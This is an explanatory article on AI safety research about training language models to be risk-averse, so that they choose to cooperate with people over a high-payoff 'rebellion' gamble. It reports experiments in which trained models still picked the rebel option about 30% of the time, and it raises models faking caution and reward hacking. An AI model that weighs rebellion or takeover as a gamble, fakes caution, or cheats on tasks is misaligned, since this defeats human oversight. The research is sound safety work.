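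A CARA agent would become much more cautious than the models as the stakes rise. An even chance of $20 or nothing is worth $10 on average. An agent with α = 0.01 would accept about $9.50 for certain instead, so it also gives up 5%. If the prize were $20 million, a model that gives up 15% would accept $8.5 million for certain, while the CARA agent would accept $69. The models become more cautious at higher stakes, but by far too little to suggest a ceiling, since a utility of w^0.81, which grows without limit, would also lead an agent to give up 15%.

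The models may have picked up this caution from human writing, since people also become more cautious as the stakes rise. It may also come from training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that this training consistently made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher score on ethics went with a 2–8% lower appetite for risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* warns that a test at one level of stakes can't show how a model will behave at another.

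This is a serious problem for developers who want to train a model to be cautious about enormous prizes, because they can't offer it a real chance to take over the world as a training exercise. They have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. They told the model in the prompts that these sums stood for correspondingly huge quantities of resources. In each choice, a safer option represented cooperating with people, and a riskier option with a far larger prize represented rebelling.

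| Training method | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating example answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

The effect is large, and the researchers found similar results in smaller and larger Qwen models, a Gemma model and a Llama model. The training didn't noticeably reduce performance on a general knowledge test, and some of the caution carried over to gambles about computing time and lives saved. The exact figures are less certain. According to the conference listing for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, the figures for the first three methods are 65%, 67% and 46%, and adjusting internal activity worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

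Even the best models chose the riskier option about 30% of the time. Over ten independent choices, such a model would have less than a 3% chance of choosing safely every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to rely on.

Small gambles also can't show whether the model has learned a utility function with a ceiling. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, but so does an agent whose utility is the square root of its money. The second agent's utility has no ceiling, so it would give up the $40 for an even chance of a large enough prize. The results at huge stakes suggest that the models had often learned something closer to the CARA pattern, but a model that had only learned to pick the likelier prize would also do well on this measure.

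In the experiment, models chose between written descriptions and could not win or lose anything. Thornley and MacAskill recommend real payments, partly because future AIs may be hard to fool with imaginary ones. Under their proposal, developers would offer small sums or computing time, carry out the gamble the AI chose and let it spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. Larger models may also respond differently. Dhoot and colleagues trained models of 9 to 31 billion parameters to be cautious as part of their general character. They found that the amount of training text mattered far more than anything else they varied, but they leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for developers to buy the models' cooperation.

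Models seem to learn caution quickly. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 32 examples, showing it each one once. According to Forethought's account, the model then made cautious choices between gambles and described itself as risk-averse when asked about its attitudes. This supports Thornley and MacAskill's hope that an AI could learn caution before it is able to fake it. But if 32 examples can make a model cautious, later training might undo the change just as easily. Thornley and MacAskill also want researchers to check whether a model that earns rewards for cheating on its tasks becomes less risk-averse, since training in one area can have surprising effects in others.
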